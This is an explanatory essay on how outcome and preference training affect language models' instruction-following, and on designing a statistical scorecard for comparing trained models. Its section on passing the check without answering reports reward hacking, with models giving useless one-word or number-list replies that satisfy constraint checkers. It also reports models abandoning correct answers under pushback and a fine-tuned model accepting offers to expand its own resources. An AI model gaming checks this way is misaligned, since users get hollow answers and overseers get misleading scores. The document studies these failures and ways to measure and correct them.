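A model can do a task without following the user's instructions about how to do it. Suppose the teacher asks how many boxes to buy, and wants the answer in lowercase letters, without commas and in fewer than 50 words. She may get the right number in a long explanation with commas, and a reward based only on correctness still gives that answer the full score.

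### What the tests check

Most tests of instruction-following use constraints that a program can verify. IFEval has about 540 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. IFBench is newer and harder, with 58 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, reports that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, so a gain on IFEval may partly reflect practice with its 25 types. FollowBench also tests requirements that programs can't always check, such as style and content, so *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses a language model to score it.

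Two other tests focus on reasoning models. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which adds one, two or three constraints to each of 420 maths problems. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave models six kinds of instruction about the reasoning they write before their answers.

MathIF scores each answer in two ways. Soft accuracy is the share of constraints the answer meets, and hard accuracy is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. If the teacher gets "twelve boxes hold only 144, so buy 13", the comma breaks one of her three constraints, so soft accuracy is 2/3 and hard accuracy is 0.

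### Training on maths alone

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models, and the best met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems. They could not isolate the cause by comparing finished models, which differ in too many ways, so they also trained four Qwen2.5 base models on about 40,000 maths problems. They used SFT on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, GRPO with a correctness reward, or SFT followed by GRPO. The SFT data covered only the 18,000 problems that QwQ-32B had solved within a length limit.

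Each cell below gives hard accuracy on MathIF, then the average score on maths benchmarks, both in percent.

| Starting model | Base | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 |
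| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 |

Instruction-following fell in all twelve cases, but most of the drops were tiny. One problem is worth 0.24 points, so Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop after GRPO alone amounts to only two problems. Only Qwen2.5-7B scored high enough before training to fall far. It met all the constraints on 67 problems before training, 33 after SFT and 44 after GRPO alone. Chance could explain any single drop in the other three models.

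SFT reduced instruction-following more than the outcome reward did. GRPO alone gave higher maths scores than SFT for all four models and preserved more instruction-following in three of them. GRPO after SFT changed hard accuracy by at most three problems in either direction, but this comparison is weak because SFT had left little instruction-following for GRPO to reduce.

A correctness reward could still teach a model to follow constraints less often if they make problems harder, just as it made hedging rarer on the pencil question. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.4% of the MathIF problems without constraints and 64.3% with them. But ordinary maths problems don't include such constraints, so if training on them makes a model follow instructions less well, the effect has to carry over from problems without constraints to prompts that have them.

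Outcome training may do little harm to instruction following in a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues found that GRPO training on tool use made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invent tools far more often, and they checked whether this was because the model had stopped following instructions. It still followed them almost as well as before. Its IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on ComplexBench, which combines several dependent constraints, fell from 60.8 to 59.4. The 2.6-point drop on IFEval, which has about 540 prompts, could be noise.

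### Does long reasoning push the instruction out of reach?

Fu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes models follow instructions less well because it puts the instruction further from the final answer, so the model attends to it less. In their tests, answers with longer reasoning broke more constraints. But models also followed constraints less well on hard problems, which normally need more reasoning, so difficulty may explain part of the link with length.

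They therefore lengthened the reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" whenever a small model was about to stop reasoning. Soft accuracy on grade-school problems fell as they raised the number of additions from two to eight. This test compares different lengths of reasoning on the same problems, but it covers only one model, and the repeated interruptions may lower accuracy for reasons other than length.

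In another experiment, they continued training the same model with a correctness reward and different limits on answer length. Answers over the limit received no reward.

| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
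| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The table doesn't consistently show the inherent trade-off between reasoning and obedience that Fu and colleagues describe. With the 4,000-token limit, the model's maths score rose by almost 4 points, while its hard accuracy fell by one problem out of 420. Doubling the limit lowered hard accuracy by another 11 problems and didn't improve the maths score.

Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning also helped. It raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the model's share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The distance explanation predicts this improvement, but a reminder might also help a model that hardly reasons, and the experiment did not test one.

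Reasoning before answering can make a model follow instructions less well, even without additional training. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and the prompt lowered IFEval scores for 13 of them. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so additional training can't have caused the drops.

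Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but forgot a word limit, or added something meant to be helpful, such as English text in an answer that was supposed to be only in another language. Distance could explain the forgotten word limit, but it's a less natural explanation for the extra English.

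They also measured how much the models attended to the words of the constraint while writing the answer, and found that this attention was lower after reasoning. Part of the drop may be automatic. Attention weights add up to 1, so the reasoning text takes some share of them whether or not the constraint has less influence on the answer.

The ReasonIF results are even harder to explain by distance from the instruction, because the reasoning starts right after the prompt. Across six open models, compliance averaged 57.3% when an instruction applied to the answer and 15.6% when the same instruction applied to the reasoning. No model ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals. Kwon and colleagues point out that outcome training places little emphasis on reasoning traces. That may well explain the gap, but they did not compare the finished models with earlier checkpoints. Fine-tuning one of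 the models on 238 examples of compliant reasoning raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

### Rewards that include the constraints

Outcome training can also improve instruction-following a good deal. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on a mix of tasks with constraints, maths questions and science questions. A program scored answers on the constraints it could check. For others, such as imitating an author's style, a reward model estimated the probability that the answer met the constraint. This reward model was trained on pairs of the language model's own answers, one written with the constraint in the prompt and one without.

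A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval. Its average over six other benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, stayed at 52.0, as gains on some offset drops of 1.3 and 2.7 points on two maths competitions. The model also improved from 55.2 to 60.7 on ComplexBench, whose constraints differ from those in training, so the improvement extended beyond the constraints it was trained on.

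The effect of SFT on instruction-following also depends on the training data. In *Olmo 3*, adding up to 100,000 constraint-following examples to a small SFT mix of reasoning traces raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4. The losses in the MathIF experiment therefore come largely from training on maths alone. Neither SFT nor outcome training has to reduce instruction-following if the data or the reward includes it.

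### Preference training: obeying constraints or pleasing a judge?

The released stages of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model separate these two kinds of improvement. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to general requests. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
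| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO raised the judged score, AlpacaEval, by 6.7 points and lowered both constraint scores by about 2. The final stage, which directly rewarded obeying constraints, raised the constraint scores by 12 to 13 points but AlpacaEval by only 1.5. So in this model, preference training improved only the judged score, and nearly all the later gain in obeying constraints came from reinforcement learning.

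The preference data may explain this. About 23,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts came from collections of precise instructions, but the answers were labeled by which model wrote them, not by which one met the constraints. Even a judge's choice between two answers doesn't reliably show whether the instructions were followed, since the better answer may still break one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes building a new benchmark partly because an existing one relied on preferences between pairs of answers.

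Tülu 3's preference stage had a more suitable training signal because GPT-4o rated responses on instruction-following, among other things. The model's IFEval score then rose by only 1.3 points during RLVR, perhaps because it had less left to learn from IFEval-style constraints than Olmo 3 did.

But a model can score high without preference training. *VerIF* (2025) applied reinforcement learning on constraints directly to Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, with QwQ-32B helping to verify the answers. Ren and colleagues quote an IFEval score of 87.1 for the resulting model. They also quote 82.4 for SPAR, a model of similar size that used DPO to improve instruction-following, so preference training can produce a high score too. These figures come from separate papers, so small differences between them mean little.

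### Passing the check without answering

A constraint checker doesn't assess whether an answer is useful. If the teacher asks for an explanation in which no word appears more than once, the single word "boxes" passes. Training can therefore teach a model to give useless answers that satisfy the checker. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the reward while defeating its purpose.

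Leading models already give such answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer using exactly five numbers. The model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint. Three judge models gave this answer an average of 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

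To see whether training causes this, Yoon and colleagues trained five models with GRPO on about 95,000 requests with one to five constraints each, rewarding only the share of constraints met. The models were two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how well the answers to IFBench prompts served the underlying request. The table shows averages over the five models. It also includes averages for versions trained with a remedy called CALIF.

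| Model | Prompts with constraints met | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

One model trained only on constraints answered "config" when asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, it had given a short, adequate explanation that also met the constraint.

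Judges often rate longer answers higher, and the smallest model's answers shrank from 485 tokens to 152, so length may account for some of the lower ratings. Some constraints also make a thorough answer impossible. But quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, which shows that it could meet them with better answers.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. For the smallest model, raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 restored the original quality, but the model then met the constraints on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than the 22.2% before training.

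CALIF instead adds a measure of whether the answer suits the request. It computes how probable the starting model would find the answer y if the user had made the request x without any constraints, averaged over the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

"Config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it scores low. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt with the constraints, which sets the lower limit, and without them, which sets the upper limit. An answer scoring between the limits earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit earns the usual reward with no bonus, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

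Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.8. A one-word answer that passes the check but scores −5 earns 1, and a proper explanation that passes and scores −1.2 earns 1.1. Even this small bonus can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts meet the constraints and four get the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

The upper limit is necessary because very predictable text can be useless. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that grew with the probability and had no upper limit, the smallest model learned to repeat itself. Its answers reached an average of 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

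CALIF kept less than half of the gain in following constraints, but answer quality did not fall. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol rated CALIF's answer better on 1,065 of 1,500 prompts and the constraint-only model's better on 222. On three other benchmarks that also judge content, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint-only reward did so in 14. The harm from the constraint-only reward varied between models. The smallest model without reasoning got worse on all nine measures, while the larger Qwen3 model with reasoning improved on six.

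The released Olmo 3 models show a milder version of the same pattern. In all three pairs of DPO and final checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the final model met more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly during its final training stage. The reward may explain the difference, since in that stage a judge scored ordinary chat while a program scored the prompts with constraints.

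Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the 0.1 bonus to answers that a judge model rated above its average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 scored slightly higher on quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met constraints less often (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge had the same instructions in training as in the quality test, which favours the judge method on quality. Adding a preference signal to the checker's reward can protect the content of answers, but developers then have to run the judge throughout training.

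## How should a scorecard for the two kinds of model be built and read?

Anyone choosing between an outcome-trained and a preference-trained model will probably have to measure the side effects themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration results.

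A small laboratory can build the scorecard with one SFT checkpoint and two models trained from it, one with a checker's reward and the other on preferences. Before generating any outputs, the laboratory writes down its measures, its planned comparisons and how large a change would count as harm. It then gives all three models the same items and runs the SFT checkpoint on them a second time.

The second run is a null test. The true difference between two runs of one model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan (2026) ran this test on 40 model configurations in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, using 30 questions, each worded six ways. Two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

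### Six measures and six checks

The table gives a workable set of choices. A change from the SFT checkpoint counts as harm if it is at least the stated size and its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Property | Main measure | Check | Items and answers per model | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | AUROC of stated confidence | ECE on the same answers | 2,000 factual questions, one answer each | Falls by 0.05 |
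| Variety | Semantic diversity among right answers | pass@k for k from 1 to 16 | 300 maths problems, 16 answers each | Falls by a fifth |
| Deference | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers dropped after the same objection | 1,500 questions, one two-turn conversation each | Rises by 5 points |
| Honesty | Statements under pressure that contradict the model's neutral answer | Evasions, and facts without a consistent neutral answer | 1,000 facts, three neutral answers and one under pressure | Rises by 5 points |
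| Abstention | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | 1,000 of each, one answer each | Falls by 5 points |
| Instruction-following | Prompts on which the answer meets every constraint | A judge's rating of the answers that pass | About 540 IFEval prompts, four answers each | Falls by 5 points |

This comes to about 18,000 answers per run, or 72,000 for three models and the repeat. A laboratory that also wants to test how models respond to harmful requests needs another row, with harmless requests that look similar as the check.

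The checks are needed because a main measure can change for reasons other than the one it is meant to detect. For example, if a model abandons more of its right answers after an objection but also abandons many more of its wrong ones, it may have become better at reconsidering. If the rates for right and wrong answers rise equally, it has probably just become more compliant.

Three of the measures need a fixed set of items that is the same for every model. Capitulation should be counted only on questions that every model first answered correctly, honesty only on facts about which every model gives a consistent answer when asked neutrally, and variety only on problems that every model solved at least twice. Otherwise, a model that becomes more accurate will be scored on additional, harder items.

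AUROC suits this comparison better than ECE, which can improve just because accuracy rises, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, so the laboratory should choose the groups in advance.

The item counts come from a formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a yes-or-no measure with one answer per item, it reduces approximately to

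$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2},$$

where d is the share of items on which the two models differ and δ is the difference to detect. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a test at the 5% level. Detecting 5 points takes about 630 items if the models differ on a fifth of them, and 940 if they differ on 30%. The table allows for items that drop out because the models don't all qualify.

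The five-point minimum is a judgement about what matters in practice. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model comparison in which the same minimum was set before the results were in, and a small p-value was also required. A hospital might care about a change of one point, but detecting that takes 25 times as many items as detecting a change of five.

### Settings that must match

The three models should get identical prompts in the chat template they learned during SFT. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models did worse on maths without the template. They also found that the same model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Kaplan saw differences of up to about 3 points between servers. Running the three models side by side on one machine is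 safest.

Researchers disagree about how to set temperature when comparing models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model, since temperature alone moved accuracy by up to 15 points in their tests. Tu and colleagues ask for shared settings. Tuning is reasonable for finding each model's best accuracy, but temperature directly changes how varied the answers are. If two models run at different temperatures, the difference between their variety scores partly reflects the temperatures. The main comparison should therefore use one shared temperature, and a second run can use the one each developer recommends.

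Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a mistake. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it scores either 0 or 1 on each question. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

**Token limit.** An equal limit can still be unfair to a model that writes longer answers, as in Yang's test of DeepScaleR. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues measured a median answer length of 9,780 tokens for DeepScaleR and 16,363 for its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The limit should be high enough that nearly all answers finish, and the scorecard should report the share that don't.

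Some models can either reason before answering or answer directly, and a scorecard for such a model should report results for both modes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would turn down offers to expand its own resources or role. With reasoning on, it turned them down 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights turned them down 30 points less often. A scorecard should also never compare one model's reasoning mode with another's direct answers.

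**Number of attempts.** If one model gets 16 attempts and the other gets only one, the scorecard compares search with no search. Even with equal attempts, one model can use more tokens. At the median lengths above, the starting model used two-thirds more tokens per attempt than DeepScaleR. A user who pays by the token needs a second curve that plots accuracy against tokens.

### The minimum standard of Tu and colleagues

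Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR, which they say also suits SFT and RLHF. It asks for three things:

1. **Equal sampling budgets.** Both models get the same number of attempts and the same decoding settings. The report shows a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, with at least three seeds and a measure of spread.
2. **Calibration, abstention and judge checks.** Each accuracy figure comes with the share of questions not attempted, the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and a calibration measure. If a model judges the answers, it scores the same answers again under different prompts or orderings, and the report gives the spread.
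3. **A contamination screen.** Researchers search the training data for test questions where they can, and test whether the model can complete questions it has only partly seen. At least one test set must show no sign of memorization.

The second requirement stops a model from looking better only because it guesses more. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 65 right, so its score rises by 5 points. But it may have got the same 60 right as before, plus only 5 of the 20 it used to decline.

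Tu and colleagues reran published models with 32 attempts per problem, one prompt family and one checker. Hochlehnert and colleagues had earlier done a similar test with ten runs. All the models below started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the figures are percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | Published | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
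| Starting model | Not compared | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |

Open-RS3's gain disappears in both reruns. DeepScaleR keeps a 7- or 8-point advantage, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it also improved reliably on other tests. They didn't count STILL-3's 6-point lead as significant, because individual runs varied by about 5 points.

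Across the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, eight scores fell on rerun and six rose. They point out that some of the published figures used different metrics or decoding settings. The differences therefore can't show which control mattered. There is good evidence that published gains are fragile, but it doesn't show that most are false.

Tu and colleagues' evidence of contamination is harder to interpret. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. They take the contrast as a sign that the model had already seen MATH-500. But even with the complete problems, it solved only about 7% of AIME 2025 (two of 30), compared with 68% of MATH-500. Its score of zero on the shortened AIME problems is therefore weak evidence about memorization. Reproducing the hidden words exactly would be better evidence than reaching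 the right answer.

Two models trained from the same SFT checkpoint share whatever their base model memorized, so memorized test answers are less of a problem when comparing them. They can still bias the comparison if one kind of training brings them out more than the other, or if one branch's training prompts include test items. The laboratory should therefore search both branches' prompts for test items. If the outcome reward covered IFEval's types of constraint, IFBench is the fairer test of instruction-following.

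### Can a judge favour preference-trained models?

Scoring the same answers under several prompts catches an unstable judge, but a stable judge can still be biased. Kaplan's classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, which shows only that it was consistent.

Judges and preference-trained models may favour the same kinds of answers because they can learn from the same kind of data. *FairJudge* (2026), for example, describes a judge trained with DPO on chosen and rejected verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that language-model judges and reward models both favour longer answers. A judge may therefore overrate a model that learned to write longer answers in preference training.

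Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having judges with and without preference training mark both kinds of model. Kaplan points out that a judge's faults cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models, but they don't cancel if training changes the feature that misleads the judge. Suppose both models give in to the user on 30% of questions, but one does it bluntly and the other politely. A judge that recognizes 90% of the blunt cases and 70% of the polite ones would put the rates at 27% and 21%, a 6-point difference that doesn't exist.

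A better judge may not solve this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found several even in strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judges also differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of its four judges shared a bias about length and the fourth did not have it, and warns that agreement with human preferences can hide such differences. In *UDA* (2025), models rated their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

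It helps to score answers with a program where possible. Otherwise, the laboratory should ask a judge model a narrow question, such as whether the final answer is still 13, rather than which response is better. Two judges from different model families are better than one, and neither should have helped train the models being compared, which rules out Qwen3-32B for Olmo 3. People should then label about 100 answers from each model so that the laboratory can compare each judge's error rates on the two models.

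### Comparing the same items

Suppose the preference-trained model gives in on 330 of 1,000 shared questions and the outcome-trained model on 300. Item by item, the results are:

| | Outcome-trained gives in | Outcome-trained holds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained gives in | 270 | 60 |
| Preference-trained holds | 30 | 640 |

The difference is 3 points. The 910 questions on which the models behaved alike don't help to decide which gives in more, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the other 90. With b = 60 and c = 30, the standard error is

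$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{89.1}}{1000} = 0.94\%.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 4.9 points.

Someone who saw only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67 + 0.30 \times 0.70}{1000}} = 2.1\%,$$

and the interval would run from −1.1 to 7.1. The same answers would now seem compatible with no difference, because this calculation ignores the fact that both models found the same questions difficult.

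The exact McNemar test, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains it, calculates how likely such a split would be if each differing item were equally likely to go either way. A split of 60 to 30 or more uneven, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.002.

Some of the differences between the models on individual items will be noise. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items the first time and eight the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. Sampling several answers per item and averaging them removes much of this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference on the 164 problems of HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. His estimates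 come from tests of correctness, so noise in the other measures may behave differently. Both kinds of training can also change how sharp a model's distribution is, and Wang advises caution with averages when that happens, which is another reason to show the whole pass@k curve.

If the user objects to each answer in four ways, the four results for a question are related and shouldn't be counted as separate items, so the laboratory should resample whole questions when it calculates a confidence interval. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping could make standard errors three times too small. AUROC and ECE don't give a score for each item, so they also need resampling, with the same questions drawn for both models each time. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons, so a small laboratory doesn't have to write the statistical code itself.

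### Training runs and repeated tests

The interval from 1.1 to 4.9 applies only to these two sets of weights. Sampling more answers or questions can't show what would have happened if the laboratory had trained the models again.

The amount of variation between training runs differs from study to study. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three runs of each of several recipes for outcome training on code. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was half a point or less in a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 point in a 7-billion-parameter one. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose scores varied more between three seeds than they did with any change to the data or recipe. The language and length of its reasoning hardly varied across the same seeds, so a laboratory can't assume that one side effect is as stable as another.

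Suppose three pairs of training runs give differences in capitulation of 3, 0.5 and 4 points. The average is 2.5, with a 95% interval of −2.0 to 7.0. If two more pairs give 2 and 3, the average stays at 2.5 and the interval narrows to 0.9 to 4.1. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a way to account for uncertainty from both seeds and items by resampling the seeds first, then the items within each seed. A laboratory with one run per method can still draw conclusions about those two models, but not about the training signals.

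Testing six measures also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 26%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The correction should cover every test the laboratory planned, and tests it thought of after seeing the results should be reported under a separate heading.

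### A filled-in scorecard

All the numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows results for a checkpoint from earlier in the outcome-training run, with the same accuracy as the preference-trained model.

| Measure | SFT | Outcome-trained | Preference-trained | Preference minus outcome (95% interval) | Outcome-trained, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 74% | 66% | −8 (−11 to −5) | 66% |
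| AUROC of confidence | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.64 |
| Diversity of right answers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | 0.16 |
| Right answers dropped | 15% | 14% | 24% | +10 (7 to 13) | 15% |
| Contradicts neutral answer | 30% | 31% | 33% | +2 (−2 to 6) | 30% |
| Declines unanswerable questions | 55% | 38% | 52% | +14 (11 to 17) | 51% |
| Meets every constraint | 70% | 67% | 70% | +3 (0.1 to 5.9) | 69% |

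In the released models, outcome training has harmed calibration, variety and abstention, and preference training has harmed variety and made the model give in more often. These findings assume that every change large enough to count as harm also has an interval that excludes zero.

The difference in instruction-following isn't significant after Holm's correction. Its p-value is about 0.04, the second largest of the six, so it would have to be below 0.025.

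The honesty result also needs careful reading, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Kaplan addresses this by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Here the 90% interval runs from −1 to 5, so the models could still differ by as much as 5 points.

When both models were 66% accurate, they declined nearly the same share of unanswerable questions (51% for the outcome-trained model and 52% for the preference-trained one). The released outcome-trained model declines only 38%, so comparing the released models would suggest that outcome training itself stops a model from saying "I don't know". Most of the fall in declined questions came with the last 8 points of accuracy, so a developer might stop the run earlier or add unanswerable questions to it. The conclusion about deference stays the same, since at equal accuracy the preference-trained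 model still drops 24% of its right answers, compared with 15% for the outcome-trained model.

Someone who has to deploy one of the two released models should use the first reading. The second is better for learning about the training signals, though it doesn't match the models on KL distance. The laboratory should choose the earlier checkpoint using one set of questions and report its accuracy on another, because a checkpoint picked for scoring 66% may have reached that score partly by luck.

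Many models are released without intermediate checkpoints. The best available substitute is then to compare the two models only on questions that both got right, but one model is still more capable than the other.

### Should the six measures become one number?

Combining the measures into a single score has some advantages. A developer has to choose one model to release, and choosing between models with mixed results means weighting the measures, even if only implicitly. Fixing the weights in advance lets others criticize the choice, and it stops people from deciding afterwards that the measures their favourite model won on were the important ones. A single score also needs only one significance test.

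Averaging the measures can hide a large change in one of them, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In a preliminary test, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly changed.

The weights can also decide which model scores better. If we divide each change from the SFT checkpoint in the invented scorecard by the smallest change that counts as harm, a score of −1 means a loss just large enough to count. The outcome-trained model then scores −1.6 on AUROC and −3.4 on abstention. With equal weights, it averages −1.1 across the six measures and the preference-trained model averages −0.9, so the preference-trained model scores better. Doubling the weight on deference changes these averages to −0.95 and −1.05, so the outcome-trained model scores better.

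Neither set of weights suits every user. A tutoring company has good reason to count deference twice, while a team that runs every generated program through tests may not care about it at all, so it is better to publish the six rows and let users apply their own weights. For a release decision, a limit on each measure is often more useful than an average, because a good score for variety doesn't make up for abandoning a quarter of right answers.
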